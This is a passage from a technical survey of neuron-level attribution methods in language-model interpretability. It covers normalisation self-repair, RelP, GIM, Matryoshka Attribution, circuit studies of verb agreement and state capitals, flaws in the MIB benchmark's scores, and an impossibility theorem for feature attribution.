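$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

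Neither study removed single MLP neurons, but the normalisation argument applies to them too. A neuron's vector is much smaller than a head's, which shrinks both its direct effect and the rescaling, so the rescaling may repair just as large a share of the effect. Gradients also include this rescaling, so attribution patching understates the neuron's contribution in the same way. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the remaining repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head, and these sets varied with the prompt.

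Later layers also counteract earlier ones in unmodified models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where exactly opposite vectors would give −1 and unrelated ones about zero. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

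When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer's contribution often pointed in the missing direction. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it doesn't normally reach, and that the response to removal may come from a separate repair mechanism. Still, much of what a neuron writes may last for only one layer, so its output vector alone can poorly predict its effect on the answer.

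### Gradients for joint changes

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identified a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Removing the first token's attention score moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output drops to 0 only if both scores are removed, because all the weight then moves to the third token.

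The gradient has the same blind spot. If $w_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is the effect on $F$ of raising that weight, the gradient with respect to the token's attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = w_j \sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

For the first token, the term for the second token is zero because the two tokens have equal values, and the term for the third token is zero because that token's attention weight is zero. The correction for saturated attention doesn't help because it recomputes the effect of changing only one key, and the true effect of that change is zero.

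Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), instead estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together. It leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It flattens the softmax by dividing the attention scores by 2. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, this raises the third token's weight from 0.3% to 3.9%, so the gradient no longer almost vanishes.
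- It holds the scaling factor in each normalisation step fixed, which removes the repair that Rushing and Nanda described.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, including the two products in a gated neuron. If the input is 3 and the factors are 4 × 3 and 5 × 3, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but gradient times activation gives 360 because it credits the input once through each factor.

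On a standard benchmark for locating circuits, GIM beat the earlier gradient methods on one of two scores and roughly matched the best of them on the other. These tests ranked connections between components, and further tests ranked input words, but none ranked individual neurons.

Most of the gain seems to come from the fixed scaling factor and the halving. In one test, Edin and colleagues removed the words that GIM ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell. On yes-or-no questions with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the full method scored 0.59. Without the flatter softmax it scored 0.53, without the fixed scaling factor 0.37, and without the halving 0.09. On several other models and datasets, leaving out the flatter softmax made almost no difference or even helped.

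GIM and the corrected attribution patching estimate different things, so an adjustment that improves one estimate can make the other worse. In a geometric analysis, Kramár and colleagues found that holding the scaling factor constant generally makes the estimate of exact patching less accurate when the change is small, as it is for a neuron. Leaving the rescaling in is therefore better for predicting the result of removing one neuron, but there is a reason to take it out when measuring how much the neuron added before the rest of the model compensated. GIM also assumes that every change affects all the interacting attention scores, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

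### Neurons for 46 tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used plain attribution patching to test whether models handle different kinds of thinking with different neurons. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

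Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues scored each neuron at the last token of the prompt, using the difference between the two answers' logits as the output measure, and added up its scores over all the pairs. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

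The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains, which means they shared roughly 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the overlaps separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the division between kinds of reasoning in the other models reflects reasoning and not just vocabulary, although GPT-2 is also far smaller than those models.

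They then tested the neurons directly. While a model worked on one task, they took the neurons selected for a different task and gave them the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt. These are the average drops in accuracy, in per cent:

| Domain the neurons came from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
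| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All domains | 25.9 | 2.5 |

This is good evidence that the models use the selected neurons, and do so selectively. The experiment intervened on real activations, so its results did not depend on the accuracy of the linear estimate. It never tested neurons on the task used to select them, which would have made an effect much easier to get. The neurons from other domains were also a control, because each set was the same size and mattered for some task.

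The swap is gentler than brain damage, to which Han and colleagues compare it. If the swapped neurons carry the second number in a sum, a model that answers 102 instead of 101 can still add, but it received the other number. This is less of a concern because setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results.

A larger concern is that the domains may be less separate than the overlaps suggest. Patching misses neurons that respond the same way to both prompts, so all 46 lists could omit general-purpose neurons that help a model read the question or produce an answer. The 3.0% overlap across domains is also about 60 times what random sets of this size would share. Some of the overlap within domains may come from task format, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

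The lists are probably incomplete in other ways too. They cover only the last token of each prompt, so they leave out what neurons do at earlier tokens. Han and colleagues used neither GradDrop nor the correction for attention, and backups could hide more neurons. The small drop for social reasoning could mean that the tasks share few neurons, that the method missed many of them, or that other neurons took over.

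## Verb agreement and state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B

Han and colleagues kept 0.1% of neurons for every task, while Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons are enough for a single task. They first studied verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, then traced how the chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

Earlier work had suggested that neurons were a poor unit for explaining verb agreement. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) explained most of the agreement behaviour of a very small model, Pythia-70M, with fewer than 100 features from sparse autoencoders, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, they used "neuron" for any single entry of a vector inside the model, including the entries of an MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues instead measured the MLP's hidden units, before the down projection,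 and used a different attribution method.

### Sentence pairs and the logit difference

The agreement test, which Arora and colleagues took from Marks and colleagues, has four kinds of sentence:

| What the model has to handle | Example | Correct verb | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between subject and verb | The parents | are | is |
| A subject inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
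| A relative clause in between | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| A prepositional phrase in between | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence is paired with a version in which the subject is plural instead of singular, or vice versa. For each kind of sentence, 300 pairs were used to score the neurons and another 40 to test the result.

The output measure $F$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. If "have" is correct and its logit is 14, and the logit of "has" is 10, $F$ is 4. A neuron that raises both logits equally leaves $F$ unchanged, so $F$ measures how much more strongly the model predicts one form than the other, not how strongly it predicts that a verb comes next.

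Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over the training pairs and took the $k$ highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so a circuit of 200 can contain fewer than 200 different neurons. For example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears three times in the circuit for the last kind of sentence, at the subject, the preposition and the noun before the verb.

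### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Two numbers describe how well a circuit $C$ accounts for the behaviour. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference in the normal model $M$, and $F(\varnothing)$ the average when every candidate neuron is at its mean. $F(C)$ is the result when only the neurons outside the circuit are at their means, and $F(\bar C)$ the result when only those inside it are. Then

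$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{F(\bar C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose $F$ is 4 in the normal model and 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If $F$ is 3.65 when only the circuit keeps its normal values, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect circuit. If $F$ is 0.85 when only the circuit is ablated, circuit completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1, compared with 0 for a perfect circuit.

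Measuring circuit completeness reveals backups that tests of single neurons miss. If a set of neurons outside the circuit could perform the task without it, ablating the circuit would leave $F$ high. A score near zero rules out such a backup, although other sets that share neurons with the circuit might also perform the task.

A perfect score would not mean that the circuit could handle agreement alone. Only MLP neurons are candidates, so the attention blocks keep running. The ablated neurons still supply their average output, which reflects what the test sentences have in common, such as a noun in second position. They lose the information that differs between sentences, above all whether the subject is singular or plural.

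### The four rules of RelP

Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons first with integrated gradients (IG) in ten steps, then with relevance patching (RelP). They developed the second method at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), and adopted the name used in that group's paper, *RelP*. As in attribution patching, a neuron's score is the change in its activation times a gradient. But in the backward pass, RelP treats some quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the current prompt. This changes neither the forward pass nor the model used in the final ablation tests.

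Most of the rules keep the total credit constant as it passes back through the layers. Their effect is easiest to see with a baseline of zero.

Before each block, Llama divides the residual stream by its root mean square, giving $y_i = x_i/\sqrt{\overline{x^2}}$, apart from a tiny constant. Doubling every $x_i$ leaves $y$ unchanged, so the gradient-times-activation scores for each output always sum to zero. For the input (3, 4), the first output is about 0.85, but the two inputs get scores of 0.54 and −0.54. RelP holds the divisor fixed at 3.54, so the scores become 0.85 and 0.

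**SiLU**, called Swish in the formula for a gated neuron, is $z$ times $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 1$ the output is 0.73 but the slope is 0.93, so gradient times activation gives a score of 0.93, which is too high. RelP treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant 0.73, which makes the score equal the output.

RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so credit passes only through the value vectors that a head copies. A neuron that affects the answer by changing where a head attends gets no credit for that effect. Kramár and colleagues instead recalculated the weights to deal with saturated attention. Missing these neurons may matter little for agreement, if the heads attend to the subject whether it is singular or plural, but it could be a serious problem in tasks where the model has to find the right word.

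A gated neuron multiplies two numbers that depend on the same input. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6. The gradient is 3 for the first factor and 2 for the second, so gradient times activation gives each factor 6, or 12 in total, which is twice the product. RelP halves both gradients, as GIM does, so each factor gets 3 and the total equals the product.

IG gives the same split when both factors grow together from zero, because $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$. Removing either factor would take away the whole 6, so neither 3 measures the effect of removal. But without the halving, credit would double at every gated block. A path through ten of them would get 1,024 times its proper share, and neurons in early layers would look far too important.

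Arora and colleagues prove that these rules together give RelP the sum-to-total property. When $\sigma$ is held constant, doubling the input of a gated MLP block quadruples its output. For any such function, gradient times input equals twice the output, and the halving removes the extra factor of two. The proof assumes a baseline of zero. If the baseline is a contrasting sentence, the scores may not add up to the actual change in $F$, because the quantities RelP holds constant would have different values on that sentence.

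Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person who received an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated with the exact effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

Kramár and colleagues object to fixing the normalisation factor when the change is small, such as patching one neuron. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.956 by patching the whole output of a block, so it does not show how well RelP predicts the effect of patching a single neuron.

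### Two hundred neurons for agreement

With IG as the attribution method, circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from entries of the MLP outputs, even though Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position and only 131,072 output entries. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity explains the difference. It acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons, while nothing favours individual output entries. A neuron's output vector also has 4,096 entries, so capturing one neuron's contribution can take many of them.

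Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP eliminated this difference, and its circuits reached near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness at about 200 neurons. RelP also outperformed IG when the baseline was zero instead of the partner sentence. On Gemma 2 2B, too, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

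RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for IG. The difference can be larger, since the computation this kind of IG requires also grows with the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues note that this growth occurs because IG cannot vary a neuron and another neuron downstream of it in the same run.

The test pairs were new and the neurons were actually ablated, so the result is strong evidence that the model uses these neurons to choose the verb form. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is simple, because when Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

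In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, the high-scoring neurons at the subject and the preposition are generally in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun before the verb, the high-scoring neurons are mostly in very late layers and relate to the form of the upcoming verb. This is consistent with the model detecting a plural subject, carrying that information forward and then making "have" more likely than "has". But the experiments changed activations, not weights, so they do not show that these neurons store the rule.

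### From Dallas to Austin

For the second experiment, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and started the model's reply with "Answer:". A model could produce the answer, Austin, by first identifying the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had found such an intermediate step in another model, using features from a separately trained network, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find one in neurons too.

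This experiment had no partner question. It used RelP with a baseline of zero, took the sum of the five highest logits as the output measure, and kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum. This measure is less specific than the logit difference because a neuron can score well by raising all five logits equally or by raising the logit of a wrong answer among them.

The method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups: "capital" and "state" with six neurons each, "say a capital" with four, "say Austin" with three, and "Dallas" and "Texas" with two each. Some of the labels are only approximate. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un".

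The researchers tested each group by steering it, which means multiplying its neurons' activations by a number, here between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the labels. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

### What the hand selection leaves open

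Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions, written by a language model, were especially meaningful. Someone who looks through 257 descriptions for six expected groups is likely to find neurons that seem to fit. The other 234 neurons in the circuit remain unexplained. The steering strength also varied between groups, and negative multiples reverse a neuron's normal effect. A good control would steer random groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons, with the same freedom to choose the strength.

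Descriptions can also miss what a neuron does, as Arora and colleagues' work on addition shows. They traced 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer, and found at least one for each of the ten digits. One neuron separates sums ending in 7 from all others almost perfectly, but its description is about years, such as 2017, in texts on US presidents. Anyone choosing arithmetic neurons by their descriptions would probably have missed it.

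Chance matches are also less likely in the addition search, which used the known answers rather than descriptions. Arora and colleagues repeated the search for remainders after division by other numbers. For divisors such as 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, no neuron did much better than chance. A similar check would strengthen the Dallas result.

They also removed 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. This makes sense if the aim is to find neurons specific to capitals. But the model may need an always-active neuron to answer the question, so the 257 are not a complete list of the neurons it uses.

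A baseline of zero helps neurons that contribute to every question score highly, and it may have done the same for the recurring group that *Darkness Visible* found in GPT-2 small. Using a question about a city in another state as the baseline would cancel most of that contribution, so nobody would have to decide which neurons to exclude.

### One neuron that separates capitals from states

The most convincing result on capitals comes from changing a single neuron's activation on all 50 questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most cases they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

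The switch suggests that the model had already identified the state and uses this neuron to give the capital instead. A neuron's output vector is the same on every prompt, so one that plays the same role for Texas and California cannot select Austin over Sacramento. It could only favour capitals in general or disfavour states, and the names of the individual capitals must come from elsewhere in the model.

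### How far two rankings agree

RelP and IG are different estimates, so which neurons appear in a circuit might depend on the method used. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) checked this on Pythia-1B, which has 131,072 neurons. They ranked neurons by RelP for sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is", then varied the method.

| Difference between the two rankings | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
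|---|---|---|
| RelP with a baseline of zero or the partner sentence | 50, in the same order | 944 |
| RelP without or with effects through other MLP blocks | 42 | 356 |
| RelP or eight-step IG | 44 | not reported |

The low figure of 356 comes from two versions of RelP, not from RelP and IG. The version Yao and colleagues mainly used credits a neuron for effects that travel through the residual stream and attention blocks, but not for those that pass through other MLP blocks. The other version counts both. The first undervalues neurons that act through later neurons, while the second can credit an early neuron and a later one for the same effect. Yao and colleagues see no clearly unbiased choice.

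The two versions agree on 84% of the top 50 neurons but only 35% of the top 1,024. That 35% is 356 neurons, far above chance, since two random lists of 1,024 would share fewer than ten. It is therefore much safer to claim that a neuron belongs to a circuit if it ranks near the top than if it ranks several hundred places down. The Llama circuit, at about 200 neurons, is between 50 and 1,024 in size, while Han and colleagues' lists are longer, at 1,311 to 2,523.

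Yao and colleagues intervened on each list of 1,024 neurons together with the main attention heads. When they set these components to their mean values, the model lost 98% of its preference for the correct verb with one list and 95% with the other. The 16 highest-ranked neurons accounted for between 52% and 66% of what the whole list added to the effect of the heads alone. A good result for a long list is therefore weak evidence that most of its neurons matter.

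### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao and colleagues also built a much smaller circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. All 18 neurons rank in the top 35 under both versions of RelP and under IG. Setting the circuit to its mean removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb. Patching it from the partner sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value. The head alone reached 67% and 68% on these two tests, so the neurons added 11 and 15 percentage points.

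They chose this circuit partly by hand, as Arora and colleagues did with the Dallas neurons. They added a few neurons found with another method, then pruned the 21 candidates to 18. Unlike the Dallas groups, the finished circuit was tested on new kinds of sentences. It did about as well on sentences with relative clauses and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where the two scores were 73% and 82%. It did badly when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb, and the patching score fell to 42%.

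Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and on words that are not nouns. The other eight act just before the verb, and five of them reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. Setting those five to their mean activations increased that preference by about 25%. A circuit that left out neurons like these could have a faithfulness above 1.

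One of the remaining three, neuron 1160 in layer 14, is active after plural subjects, and its output vector promotes "are", "were" and "have" over "is", "was" and "has". This is consistent with the neuron storing part of the agreement rule, but only a test that changed its weights could confirm that.

The neurons involved also changed during training. Yao and colleagues counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject they needed to get at least half of the full effect on both tests. They needed 555 early in training, when Pythia-1B already got 99% of the sentence pairs right. By the end of training, they needed 31, accuracy was 95%, and a different attention head had become the main contributor.

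They repeated the count on ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random seeds. In the eight runs without training problems, the final number of neurons ranged from 6 to 58. The number needed for agreement can therefore vary widely between models with the same design, so the figure of about 200 for Llama 3.1 8B may not hold for another model, or even for a second training run of Llama 3.1 8B.

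## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and learned attribution

The agreement studies of Llama and Pythia used different tests, so they cannot show which attribution method ranks components best. In 2025 Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which scores methods on the same models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring and reports on an open competition that used it.

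### How the benchmark scores a ranking

MIB covers four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The other tasks are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. MIB includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% right, which leaves 12 combinations of model and task.

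An entry ranks a model's components, usually its attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the connections between them. The evaluators keep the top-ranked components, patch all the others with their values from a contrasting prompt, and calculate faithfulness. The formula is the same as in the agreement study of Llama, except that patching replaces mean ablation. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1% of the components. If $f_i$ is the faithfulness when a share $p_i$ of the components is kept, the main score is the area under the curve:

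$$\text{CPR} = \sum_i (p_{i+1}-p_i)\,\frac{f_i+f_{i+1}}{2}.$$

A ranking would have a circuit performance ratio (CPR) of about 1 if its circuits matched the full model at every size. Higher scores are possible and count as better.

A second score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so a lower score is better and overshooting 1 counts against a method. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

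A method can improve on CPR without improving on CMD. One team in the competition averaged the scores of three gradient methods with those of a trained mask, which had started from gradient scores. On the naming task in GPT-2, this combination had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for a form of integrated gradients (IG) alone. Both had a CMD of 0.03, so combining the methods found circuits that favoured the right answer more strongly, but none that matched the model more closely. The CPR and CMD must also come from different circuits, because circuits with a CMD of 0.03 would have a CPR close to 1.

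### Two flaws in the score

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, a September 2026 paper, Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. (Arora also led the agreement study of Llama, with different co-authors.) One flaw is that the logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness can rise far above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can then hide failures at others. Suppose faithfulness is 0 for every circuit of up to 20% of the components, 4 at 50%, and 1 at 100%, and changes linearly between those sizes. CPR is then 0.6 + 1.25 = 1.85, well above the score of 1 for matching the model perfectly, even though no circuit of 20% or less works at all.

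The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the area under the curve. A random ranking has a faithfulness of about 0 until the circuit contains half the components, and the full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. The interval from half the components to all of them alone gives a random ranking a CPR of 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. Circuits with between 0.1% and 1% of the components matter most for neurons, but they account for less than 1% of the curve's width. In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.1% of the neurons at a single token position is about 458, more than twice as many as in the whole agreement circuit.

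Arora and colleagues therefore added a score they call compactness. It uses a share that can't exceed 1, the share of test prompts on which the right answer still beats the contrasting answer. The score averages this share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

### How Matryoshka Attribution works

The trained masks that Chang and colleagues tested on planted text use a penalty to keep the number of neurons small. A stronger penalty gives a smaller circuit, so each circuit size needs its own training run. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) instead trains a single ranking for all sizes at once:

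1. Give every component $H$ a score $s_H$, starting at zero.
2. Pick a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
3. Turn the scores into mask weights between 0 and 1 with $\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Choose the constant $c_k$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
4. Run the model, replacing each component's value $h$ with $\alpha_H h + (1-\alpha_H)h'$, where $h'$ is its value on the contrasting prompt.
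5. Use the gradient of the result, usually the logit difference, to adjust the scores. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, the constant is about −1.11 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. This weighting is a soft version of keeping the top $k$. Components near the cut-off are partly patched, so the gradient can show whether their scores should rise or fall. After training, the evaluators rank the components by score and keep or patch each one completely.

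Every component's weight rises with the budget, so larger circuits always contain the smaller ones. This could be restrictive, because the best circuit of 50 components need not be part of the best circuit of 100. To see how much this matters, Arora and colleagues trained two older kinds of mask separately at many sizes. On average, the larger circuit contained 97% of the smaller one's components with one method and 90% with the other, so the restriction seems mild for heads and MLP blocks. The separate runs took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr and still scored lower.

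### The link to integrated gradients

At the start of training all the scores are equal, so every component has the same mask weight, $t = k/N$ for $N$ components. A random budget then puts the whole model at a random point on the straight path from the contrasting run to the normal one, as in IG. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent the expected scores are, up to a constant factor and a small error,

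$$s_H \propto \mathrm{IG}_H - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j,$$

where IG gives the middle of the path more weight than the ends, in proportion to $t(1-t)$. Subtracting the average doesn't change the ranking. From the second step on, the components have different weights, so MAttr measures each one's effect while the model mostly keeps the components that have looked important so far. IG never does this.

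Like joint-path IG, MAttr can find neurons that substitute for each other. Suppose the $\min(1, a+b)$ example also has a third neuron that doesn't affect the output. With a budget of 1, all three weights start at one third, so $a + b$ is two thirds and raising either weight raises the output. The weights of both useful neurons therefore rise above the weight of the third.

### Results on the benchmark

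On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses secret test data, MAttr's ranking of connections had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Much of this lead comes from the first flaw in CPR. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, and MAttr had trained on exactly that quantity. Arora and colleagues repeated the training with other goals on ten tasks, this time ranking heads and MLP blocks. When they trained MAttr to reproduce the model's own output probabilities, CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.98, but compactness stayed at 0.52. The training goal therefore largely determined CPR but made little difference to how few components could preserve the right answers.

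The comparison on heads and blocks also included exact patching. On the validation data, ranking them by the effect of patching each one alone gave a compactness of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for ten-step IG and 0.48 for MAttr. Patching in the other direction, by restoring one component at a time in the contrasting run, gave only 0.06. Measuring each component's effect exactly is evidently a poor way to choose which group to keep, similar to what Chang and colleagues found with ablation.

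For neurons, Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and eight tasks: the four kinds of agreement sentence, and four arithmetic tasks involving plain addition, months, weekdays and hours. They counted each neuron separately at each token position and gave the methods in the table about the same number of backward passes. These are the averages over the eight tasks:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
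| MAttr | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| MAttr, mostly small budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Node Pruning | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| IG, ten steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |

MAttr has by far the highest CPR, but IG finds slightly smaller working circuits. When training budgets are drawn uniformly, only about one step in 1,000 keeps fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, or about five steps in a run of 5,000. Drawing budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale trains MAttr on small circuits more often. It then narrowly beats IG on compactness but loses more than a third of its CPR. MAttr is therefore only a modest improvement over IG for finding a small set of neurons.

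Attribution patching was close to IG on agreement (compactness of 0.62 versus 0.68) but much worse on arithmetic (0.34 versus 0.52). This adds to the doubts about Han and colleagues' attribution-patching lists, some of which were for arithmetic. The neuron tests didn't include RelP, so they don't show how MAttr compares with the method that worked best in the agreement study. On heads and blocks, RelP had a compactness of 0.26, which was worse than ten-step IG.

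### High scores without the known neurons

Feucht and colleagues had used causal interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 that help compute the answers to the four arithmetic tasks. Arora and colleagues checked how many of these neurons each method ranked highly. MAttr matched or beat IG, but only with the right training settings. With the default setting of Adam, a common optimiser, it found no more of these neurons than a random ranking would.

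Adam divides each score's update by the typical size of its gradient. The score of a neuron with a tiny effect can then move as far as that of a neuron with a large effect, which obscures which neuron matters more. Raising a small constant in the divisor from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ fixed this. The default setting had worked well for heads and blocks, so a setting that works for a few hundred components may not work for millions.

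The two older masks also found the known neurons no more often than chance. Yet differentiable binary masking had an average CPR of about 3.5 on these four tasks, three times that of IG. A method can therefore greatly raise the logit difference using neurons other than those known to compute the answer, so a high CPR is poor evidence that the method has located the known neurons.

This is the reverse of the result for planted text, where trained masks recovered more neurons than IG. The training goals may explain the difference. Chang and colleagues' masks were trained to preserve the recitation of one passage, while these masks were trained to make one answer as likely as possible relative to another, which many neurons can help with. The known neurons are also a less complete ground truth than planted ones, because they come from a single layer.

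### Disagreement over MLPs and transfer between tasks

Arora and colleagues compared the methods' full rankings on MIB. The weaker gradient methods produced rankings broadly similar to MAttr's for attention heads but clearly different for MLP blocks. The stronger methods, including exact patching, ranked both much as MAttr did. Since the MLP blocks contain the neurons, a method's good results on attention heads are weak evidence that its neuron scores are reliable.

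Even the stronger methods disagreed about one attention head in the published circuit for the naming task in GPT-2. MAttr and the other trained masks ranked it highly, while IG and exact patching ranked it near the bottom. Self-repair could explain the disagreement, but a head could also rank highly because it helps exaggerate the preference for the right name.

Arora and colleagues also applied the ranking from one task to another in Llama 3.1 8B. The rankings for subtraction, addition and months transferred well, and all of them put the same two attention heads near the top. The ranking generally transferred better when the two tasks' scores were more closely correlated. This is evidence that related tasks share components, but the rankings covered whole MLP blocks, so two tasks could depend on the same block while using different neurons inside it.

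### An impossibility theorem for attribution

The benchmark compares methods by experiment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) instead proves that IG and similar methods cannot reliably answer certain questions, however carefully someone computes the scores. The paper is about attribution to a model's inputs, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the income on a loan application. A typical question is whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of a loan.

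The theorem has three main premises:

- The method has the sum-to-total property and is linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would have had if its own function were the whole model. IG meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. For a loan applicant, the question might concern incomes within 10% of the current one, while the baseline is an income of zero.
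- The possible models are varied enough. They must include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

The same limit applies to any rule that uses the score to decide between two ways the output might respond within the range, such as rising or falling. The rule's worst-case success rate on models that respond one way and its worst-case success rate on models that respond the other way add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also reaches.

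The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues depends on keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed while changing the function between there and the baseline. These changes can give the attribution score any value, so a model whose output rises near the input can get the same score as one whose output falls there.

Two functions of one variable are enough to show this:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

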